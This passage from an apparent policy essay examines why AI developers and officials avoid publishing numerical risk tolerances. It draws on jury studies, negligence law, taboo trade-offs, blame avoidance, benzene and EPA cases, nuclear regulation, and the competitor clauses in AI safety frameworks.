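He doubts that sound figures would have been enough to save the company, though, because jurors judge a decision about probabilities after somebody has died. In an escalator case, Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability". After a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of a GM pickup truck, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". Jurors could make the same complaint about a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, however carefully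 the company had chosen it.

These are jury awards, and companies may end up paying much less, as the Pinto case shows. Courts also threw out punitive damages against Ford in a Texas case about a seatbelt part, even though a witness had described Ford's practice of weighing repair costs against deaths. The part was consistent with what the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had found acceptable. A risk limit set by a regulator might similarly help an AI developer that kept to it, although courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

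### An experiment with potential jurors

Famous verdicts can't show how much a risk analysis adds to the damages, because nobody knows what the same jury would have awarded without it. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested the effect on 489 adults eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, but chose not to. It had since changed the design, and the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. After reading standard legal instructions, participants said whether they would award punitive damages and how much.

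The versions differed in what analysis the company had done. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, describes a follow-up study with 206 people that tested two more versions.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the compensation figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
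| Valued each life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer did an analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: the company explained how similar analyses had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's method received the heaviest punishment. At $3 million per life, saving ten people was worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the change, so a regulator using the same figures might not have required it. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a figure that participants felt they had to exceed to teach the company a lesson.

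There is better evidence that analysis increased the size of awards than that it made punishment more likely. Viscusi claimed both in the abstract of the working paper, but in the published abstract he claimed only that sound analyses "did not reduce the likelihood" of punitive damages, which matches his 2015 account. A company gained little by not doing the analysis, since 85% of participants wanted to punish it anyway.

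Participants in Viscusi's study read a short description and filled in a survey, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a handbook chapter, warns that results from mock juries may not carry over to real trials when the materials leave out cross-examination. Viscusi did avoid another weakness the chapter mentions, the use of college students as jurors.

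The larger difficulty in applying the experiment to AI is that every analysis in it weighed money against lives. A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't put a price on a life, so it gives jurors no dollar figure to exceed. Viscusi's results don't show whether jurors would find such a limit less offensive than Ivey's $2.20, or would multiply it by the number of possible victims and be just as angry.

### The arithmetic of negligence

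The law of negligence does not condemn weighing costs against risks. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor, proposed a formula that depends on doing so. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

> B < P × L

Take a $50 million safeguard that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss:

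> 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

If the safeguard would remove the whole risk, leaving it out is negligent, because it costs $50 million and the expected loss is $100 million. If it would remove only 40% of the risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $40 million, and the developer could leave it out without being negligent. Under Britain's ALARP rule, with a factor of ten, an operator would have to spend up to $1 billion, ten times the expected loss, to remove the whole risk.

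Now suppose the developer has a written limit of 1 in 500 for this disaster. The model's risk of 1 in 1,000 is within the limit, but leaving out the safeguard is still negligent. The plaintiffs' lawyer could describe the limit as a decision to accept an expected loss of $200 million to avoid spending $50 million. The jury might remember that description, even though it is slightly unfair because the limit is a maximum rather than a target.

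With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same developer would have had to reduce the risk before release. If it cut the risk to 1 in 20,000, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, and the formula would not require a further precaution that cost more than that. The defence could show the jury a strict limit, the risk estimate, and the money spent to meet the limit. The developer would be in the worst position if it had that limit, estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 and released the model anyway, because its own documents would show that it knew the risk was too high and went ahead.

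In a real case, the two sides would also dispute P. If the defence persuaded the jury that the original risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be only $10 million and the $50 million safeguard would no longer be required. Juries usually hear a general instruction about reasonable care rather than a formula. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also consider precedent, expert opinion, safety laws and industry customs.

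### Saying nothing is also risky

A developer can't escape liability just by not writing a number down. Under the Restatement, a person is also reckless if they have reason to know the facts but fail to recognise a high risk that a reasonable person would have seen. AI companies would find it especially hard to plead ignorance, because they publish lists of the disasters they are worried about. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect these lists to support the argument that at least some serious misuse is foreseeable. The companies have therefore already given plaintiffs much of what a written tolerance would provide, though a tolerance would also be evidence of how much risk they were willing to take.

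Records of careful work can help a defendant. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a proposed AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) note that companies can already cite their compliance with best practices as evidence of reasonable care. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers published risk tolerances, a company without one might have to explain why. But the first company to publish one has no industry custom to cite in its defence.

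GM's later experience shows the danger of avoiding the subject. In 2014 the company recalled cars with ignition switches linked to fatal crashes. It had told employees to avoid words such as "defect", and Viscusi found no sign of a systematic safety analysis in the 315-page report on its internal investigation. He suspects that the earlier verdicts had taught GM to stop putting such things in writing, but acknowledges that the cause is unknown.

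The lack of an analysis did not protect GM. It paid the maximum fine of $35 million for failing to report the problem, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. A simple analysis would have favoured a recall. At the Transportation Department's figure of $9.1 million per life, preventing even the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged was worth $118 million, more than the recall's estimated cost of $100 million.

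### Whether liability explains the silence

The claim that fear of lawsuits keeps AI developers from stating a number is inferred from their incentives and from what happened to carmakers. In their frameworks, Anthropic and Microsoft give scientific uncertainty and flexibility as their reasons, not liability. This is weak evidence against a legal motive, because a company whose lawyers advised against stating a number would have little reason to publish that advice.

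Securities law could also discourage developers from publishing a number. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose material risks, but they can generally describe them in words. If a developer published a limit of 1 in 10,000 while concealing an internal estimate of 1 in 1,000, shareholders who later lost money could argue that it had misled them. A promise of "acceptable" risk would be harder to contradict. But investors can also sue over a vague statement that hides a known danger, so the safest course is to keep public and internal accounts consistent. These points follow from the general rules and do not show that securities lawyers shaped any developer's framework.

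Liability explains some omissions more convincingly than others. OpenAI's and xAI's severity thresholds include death tolls that would look grim to a jury, and lawyers who wanted to keep every alarming number out of the frameworks would have removed them. A lawyer might still treat a probability differently, because it describes how much risk the company will accept, while a severity threshold describes a disaster the company wants to prevent.

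The threat of damages is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it has, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous. A developer with $50 billion in assets would lose all of it in either a $100 billion disaster or a $1 trillion one. Fear of a jury is therefore a better reason to avoid a written limit on cyberattacks that cost a few hundred million dollars than on a pandemic that kills millions.

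## Why officials avoid naming tolerable deaths

Governments also avoid stating a risk limit, but fear of juries doesn't explain why, since victims can rarely sue a minister for setting one too loosely. Psychology and political science offer two other explanations: many people take offence when somebody weighs lives against money, and politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Both ideas long predate frontier AI, and their evidence comes from hospitals, factories and air pollution.

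### A child's life or a million dollars

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value "sacred" if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. They call weighing a sacred value against money a taboo trade-off, and weighing one sacred value against another, such as one life against another, a tragic trade-off.

In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In the taboo version, Robert could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1 million cost of the transplant on hospital needs such as better equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and thought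 for a long time. The researchers also varied whether he saved Johnny. They combined ratings such as "immoral", "unfair" and "disgusted" into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1 million over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One boy over the other (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Johnny gets his transplant in both versions in the first row, but participants were much angrier with Robert if he had hesitated. They most wanted to punish him, for instance by removing him from his job, when he thought long and hard and then chose the money. When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to take his time. Because the slow decision was always the difficult one too, the experiment can't show whether people minded the time he took or the fact that he was torn.

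This is awkward for an official who wants to set a risk limit responsibly. A minister who declares that safety comes first resembles the version of Robert who saved Johnny at once, while one who commissions studies, holds hearings and announces a limit of 1 in 10,000 has publicly shown that she took a long time to decide.

The comparison is imperfect because Johnny's case involves a named person and a sum of money, whereas a risk limit concerns unknown victims and need not mention money. The taboo also varies with politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded.

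A later review, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), also reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. American nuclear advisers did something similar in 1980 when they weighed lives against lives by comparing deaths from reactors with deaths from coal. A minister could likewise compare the people an AI-assisted attack might kill with those whom AI-designed medicines might save. This would be harder if her main reason for accepting the risk were economic growth.

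### Whose name is on the number

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver lists ways to avoid blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and "passing the buck".

Suppose a minister sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills 1,000 people, and such an attack happens three years later. The attack doesn't prove the risk exceeded the limit, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but any journalist can find out who chose the figure. If the minister had required only "appropriate safeguards", she could blame the developer for not providing them, the developer could point to the evaluator who approved the model, and the evaluator could say that the law never defined "appropriate". The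 political scientist Christopher Hood divides the participants in such disputes into "blame makers" and "blame takers", and vague wording increases the number of possible blame takers.

If the limit works, by contrast, nobody can identify the people it saved, but companies may still tell the minister that it has cost them business.

A numerical limit can also protect officials, but mostly those who apply it. An inspector who approved a reactor can show that it met the limit. The person who set the limit has no such defence, so each official has a reason to want a limit as long as someone else sets it.

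There is some evidence that leaders can benefit from accepting blame. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in experiments that people thought better of leaders who took responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected blame. However, the study concerns how leaders should respond after a crisis, and executives were generally better off without one. A minister deciding whether to publish a limit can still hope that no crisis will happen, or that it will happen after she leaves office.

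### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

American workplace regulators had to address acceptable risk in 1980, after trying to regulate without setting a number for it. Benzene, a chemical used in fuels and solvents, can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without having shown how many workers this would save. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

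In this case, the industry wanted a number. Its witnesses testified that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years, even under the most conservative extrapolation. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA thought the exposure data were too poor for such an estimate. It added that any increase in cancer risk would oblige it to choose the most protective level. If OSHA had accepted the figure, employers could have argued that preventing two deaths in six years did not justify the cost.

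The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four. The law review article *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Stevens wrote the main opinion, in which he and three other justices held that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could impose a new standard.

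Stevens and two of the others also gave examples of what they meant. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If regularly inhaling petrol vapours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider it significant.

The million-fold gap between the examples is misleading because the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Somebody who has five drinks a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks, for a lifetime risk of about 1 in 7,800. The "clearly" insignificant risk is then only about eight times smaller than the one that might be significant. The three Supreme Court justices did not state the two risks for a common unit of exposure, and AI developers also tend to forget to do this.

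In the same part of the opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court justices left OSHA to decide where to draw the line. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought this was Congress's job. He would have struck down the relevant part of the law because it didn't indicate how safe a workplace had to be. Congress had left the choice to OSHA, which tried to avoid it by asking only what was feasible, and the Court returned it to the agency. This looks like buck-passing, although judges have good legal reasons not to choose risk limits themselves.

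OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

### "Senior Discount, 37% Off"

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already put a dollar value on the lives that cleaner air would save, but it got into trouble when officials in two studies added an alternative calculation that varied the value by age. *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (Seelye and Tierney, 2003) reported that this calculation valued the life of a person under 70 at $3.7 million and that of an older person at $2.3 million.

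Critics called this the "senior death discount". At an EPA hearing in Los Angeles, some protesters wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. A 67-year-old man who had brought his 87-year-old mother asked what family would put a price on a grandparent's life. In May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman announced that the agency had dropped the discount and would never use it in decisions.

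The stickers oversimplified the case made by John Graham, the White House official behind the method. He wanted to count the years of life a rule would save as well as the number of lives, which could favour measures that protect children. Some of his calculations even valued each remaining year of an older person's life more highly, at $273,000 compared with $172,000 for people under 65. Even so, a spokesman for his office ended up insisting that the administration's "commitment to human life should not be questioned" and cited its support for prenatal care. This response resembles a finding from Tetlock and colleagues' hospital experiment. People who had read about the taboo trade-off were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than people who had read about the tragic one, which the researchers interpret partly as "moral cleansing".

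Environmental groups also feared that the administration would use lower benefit estimates to justify weaker rules. Carol Browner, Whitman's predecessor under President Clinton, said that counting years of life, together with other cautious assumptions, would shrink the estimated benefits of one air pollution rule from $77 billion to $8 billion. Dropping the discount left a price on life but made it the same for everyone again, and a uniform price had caused much less protest.

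In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In response to criticism, Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, said the agency would still consider lives saved, Good Morning America reported. AI developers also give uncertainty as their reason for avoiding numbers. But if the costs of a rule still appear in dollars and the lives saved do not, officials can easily give the lives too little weight. This could weaken pollution rules, as critics in 2003 worried a low value would.

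### How "adequate protection" works

Under American nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided for decades how much risk is tolerable without publishing a binding figure. According to the American Nuclear Society, former NRC commissioner William Ostendorff concluded from the law and court cases that the agency has significant discretion to decide whether protection is adequate, that it can decide case by case, and that "adequate protection" does not mean "zero risk".

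The phrase "adequate protection" also obscures the role of cost. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule under which it would order safety improvements at existing reactors only if the benefits justified the costs. A federal appeals court struck down the rule two years later because it improperly allowed the agency to consider economic costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC now weighs costs only for improvements beyond adequate protection. It can decide what counts as adequate protection, and therefore when to consider costs, without stating a number.

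In practice, costs are hard to exclude. A memorandum from the NRC considers what happens when the agency decides that public safety requires a new feature. If the agency demands the feature in plants awaiting an operating licence but exempts similar plants already running, it will find it hard to explain the difference without mentioning costs or the need for electricity.

If the NRC had instead defined adequate protection as a maximum yearly chance of death, it would have had to close any plant above that level, however badly the region needed the power. Opponents could also have demanded to know why the figure wasn't ten times lower. The NRC's published safety goals avoid this problem because they are not legal limits. Without a numerical limit for "adequate protection", the agency can declare one plant safe enough without committing itself to a decision about the next.

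### Who would choose a number for AI

The number of tolerable deaths would sound worse for AI than it does for reactors, because almost everyone is exposed to the risk from AI. If AI exposed everyone in a country of 70 million people to HSE's lower limit, a 1 in a million yearly chance of death, the expected toll would be 70 deaths a year. At HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it would be 7,000. Either limit would be strict by the norms of British industry, but if a minister adopted one, the headlines would be about the deaths.

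HSE published its limits nevertheless, so the taboo can't be absolute. But HSE had political advantages an AI minister would lack. It was a specialist regulator responding to a public inquiry, and its figures described the risk to one person rather than a national death toll.

Many officials also want the AI industry to grow. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that politicians in Washington have not agreed how far regulation should go, partly because they fear it would hamper American companies competing with China. An official responsible for both promoting an industry and keeping it safe will find it hard to name a level of risk at which promotion must stop. The Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs until Congress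 split it up in 1974, and it never set a safety goal.

It is also unclear who should decide. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, while the White House set up a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department do the testing. Each body can reasonably say that nobody has told it to decide how much risk the country should accept. A technical agency can call the choice political and leave it to politicians, who can say it is a technical matter for the agency. Freese (2026) argues in a short blog post, *The Threshold Problem*, that a threshold looks mathematical but that deciding what risk other people must live with is political.

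Officials can't cite a scientific consensus either. The latest *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries and international organisations, says some experts find human extinction from AI plausible and others do not, as quoted in the Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. The European Commission has hired METR and two other organisations to help its officials judge the risk of losing control of AI. The procurement records say a loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats", which gives no probability or death toll.

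Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was much more direct in 2025, when she said she would expect the world to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner was not worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. Her statement comes close to setting an upper limit on acceptable risk, but she is a researcher, so voters cannot remove her. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling on senators to meet and discuss the danger. Scribner's account of the episode quotes no official saying what chance would be acceptable.

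The evidence shows that naming a tolerable number of deaths is politically damaging, and that officials in other fields have backed away to avoid that damage. It doesn't prove that fear of outrage or blame keeps officials quiet about frontier AI. They don't give this as their reason, and some may never have considered the question.

### The case for saying nothing

Legislators have a good reason to use vague wording in a first law on a new technology. Those who disagree about how much risk to tolerate can still vote together for a law against "material" risks. If the bill had contained a figure, they might have fought over it until the session ended, and the public would have got no safety frameworks or protection for whistleblowers.

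An agency may also need to act before it can measure a risk. In the benzene case, Stevens and two colleagues wrote that OSHA's duty to find a significant risk was "not a mathematical straitjacket", so the agency did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm. It could act on the best available evidence and monitor workers' health in case it had set the limit too high. A statutory limit for AI might have made it harder for the Commerce Department to act in June 2026, because Anthropic could have demanded proof that the risk exceeded the limit. An early number could also be badly wrong and hard to change. The NRC's guideline on large releases turned out to be far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support.

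The people exposed to the risk benefit less from leaving the limit unstated. They cannot object to it, and they may not notice when it changes. A new administration could raise the chance of disaster it tolerates from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 without amending a law about "material" risk.

Vagueness can also hurt officials in court. OSHA wanted to protect workers more strictly than a calculation might have justified, but it lost, and its limit came nine years late. By the industry's own estimate, that delay could have led to up to three deaths among 30,000 workers, and OSHA had never accepted that the true figure was so low. A defender of vagueness could fairly blame the Court for demanding a finding at all, but OSHA would have been in a stronger position if it had offered even a rough estimate in 1978.

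The argument from discretion is weaker than it looks, because a regulator that sets a limit can still act on other grounds. An AI regulator that copied HSE's scheme could still demand improvements when a risk was below the upper limit, and would lose only the freedom to approve risks above it.

The remaining argument, about coalitions, gets weaker once the law has passed. Legislators can postpone deciding how much risk is acceptable, but the officials who apply the law decide it every time they approve or stop a model. In June 2026 the US government decided that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was too dangerous to stay online, and later that month it decided that the model was safe enough to return with more safeguards and limited access. The public never learned what probability of harm separated the two decisions, or whether anyone had written one down.

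## How competition between developers weakens fixed limits

A government that sets a risk limit can apply it to every developer in the country, but a developer's own limit doesn't bind its rivals, whose models still put the public at risk.

Suppose five developers each pose a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent. The total is about 4.9% a year. Each developer could cut its own risk to 0.1% by delaying its next model, at a cost of $2 billion. Each also values a fall of one percentage point in the total risk at $1 billion, since its staff and owners would suffer in a disaster too. (All these figures are invented.)

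| Who delays | Total yearly risk | Benefit to each developer | Cost to each developer that delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.9% | None | None |
| One developer | 4.0% | $0.9 billion | $2 billion |
| All five | 0.5% | $4.4 billion | $2 billion |

The five developers face a collective action problem, because each would gain from a limit that all five accepted but lose by adopting it alone. A developer acting alone might do even worse than the table shows, because impatient customers would move to the other four. The total risk might then fall by less than 0.9 points.

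### Anthropic's change of policy

Many people read the promise of "acceptable" risk in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic's policy had always let it relax its commitments in some circumstances, though. According to GovAI, the first version, of September 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The broader October 2024 version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models "would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote,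 as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) points out, and it made all the company's commitments conditional in principle.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. But security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

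Four revisions between April and July 2026 kept this separation. In the first of them, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 also contains two promises to delay that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
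- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

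Williams and Freund say the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors fell short. Under the new one, it starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what competitors were doing, the two policies might lead to similar safeguards. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and in those cases the starting point matters a great deal.

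The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse in private. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

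### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy encouraged Anthropic to underestimate its models' capabilities. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have required very costly safeguards or a long pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure. His experience supports the worry that binding limits give companies a reason to understate their risk.

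He also doubted that pausing alone would do much good. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to make it easier for its competitors to recruit staff and raise money. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) used biology to show why a warning might not persuade anyone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies had also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished.

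Some safeguards may be too difficult for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

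Karnofsky nevertheless rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only a government could impose a joint limit, and the invented table is too optimistic because all five developers in it want one.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and they expect much less reaction if Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies deployment. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without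 the Risk Reports.

They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

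Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages competitors to race too. On this view, Anthropic helps create the competition that it cites as a reason for not binding itself.

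A single company can still accept some delay despite competition. In his essay calling for mandatory testing, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. He acknowledged "costly delays", and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. But six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought a pause might last under the old policy.

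### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no clause about competitors, but OpenAI added one in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements for that area of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

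These conditions are stricter than those in most other frameworks, but they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. OpenAI could replace safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests with ones that stop 60% and still be more protective than a competitor that stopped half. Whether that was allowed would depend on what OpenAI considered a meaningful increase in risk.

GovAI found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in four companies' frameworks besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September, but may still lower its recommended security for a model if the model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is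 another such comparison. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the abilities that existing tools, including models with published weights, provide. Amazon's comparison with "existing tools" might also include other companies' models.

In transport, a common European principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. The AI clauses do the opposite, loosening a developer's duties by comparison with a less careful company. GovAI remarks that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

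### What has to be true for total risk to stay the same

The reasoning behind these clauses sounds plausible. If terrorists can already get help from one company's model, guarding another just as closely may seem pointless. GovAI sets out three conditions that must hold for this to be true of deliberate misuse:

- **Awareness:** attackers know about the competitor's unguarded model.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it easily.
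- **No complementarities:** using both models gives them no more help than using one.

GovAI calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Twenty know about an obscure model with no filter and use it. The other 80 try a famous chatbot, whose filter stops them. If the chatbot's developer removes the filter because the help is "already available", the number of people who get help rises from 20 to 100. The number would stay the same only if all 100 were already using the obscure model. Even then, one model might be better at planning an attack and the other at solving technical problems, so an attacker with access to both could do more than before.

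Accidents are even harder to fit into this reasoning. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, more people will be harmed when a second company releases a similarly flawed one. Each model may also add its own chance of a disaster from loss of control, and GovAI warns that escaped systems might interact and make one another more dangerous.

A company also has to judge how capable and how well guarded a competitor's model is. Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model with extra safeguards, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret, so a company can more easily conclude, wrongly, that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well guarded.

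Weakening a safeguard could also make a company easier to sue, because it would struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable after guarding against it. GovAI compares the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, but courts in some places would still hold all five operators liable.

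### Five small increases

Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, the total could drift upwards. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1%, and five developers in turn each weaken their safeguards enough to add 10% to the risk that prevails at the time:

> 1% → 1.10% → 1.21% → 1.33% → 1.46% → 1.61%

Each developer can truthfully say that it raised the risk by only 10%, but the total has risen by 61%. The fifth developer adds about 0.15 percentage points, compared with the first's 0.1, because its 10% increase applies to a risk that the others have already raised. If all five do the same again, the risk reaches 2.59%.

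GovAI calls this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguishes it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless company leads the others to drop their safeguards at about the same time. The gradual rise may be harder to stop because no single decision looks alarming. A fixed limit of 1.25% on the total would have stopped the rise at the third developer, but that developer could fairly complain that it had done only what the first two did. Somebody would therefore have to divide the permitted risk among the companies in advance, as aviation regulators did with their 100 failure conditions, and no company can do that for its competitors.

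### A number without a promise

Competition gives a developer a strong reason not to commit to a strict limit alone, but a much weaker reason not to say what the limit should be. A company could publish the level of risk it thinks every developer should meet, and say that it won't meet that level unless its competitors do too.

Anthropic already recommends stronger safeguards to the industry than it promises to adopt alone. It could add a maximum probability of harm to those recommendations without having to delay a model. Scientific uncertainty, which Anthropic gives as its reason for not specifying the tests and safeguards, therefore explains the lack of a maximum in the recommendations better than competition does.

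The timing also counts against competition as the main explanation. Anthropic gave no figure for "acceptable levels" even when it still presented them as its own commitment, before it rewrote its policy around the collective action problem. However, it may have already foreseen that problem when it wrote the footnote.

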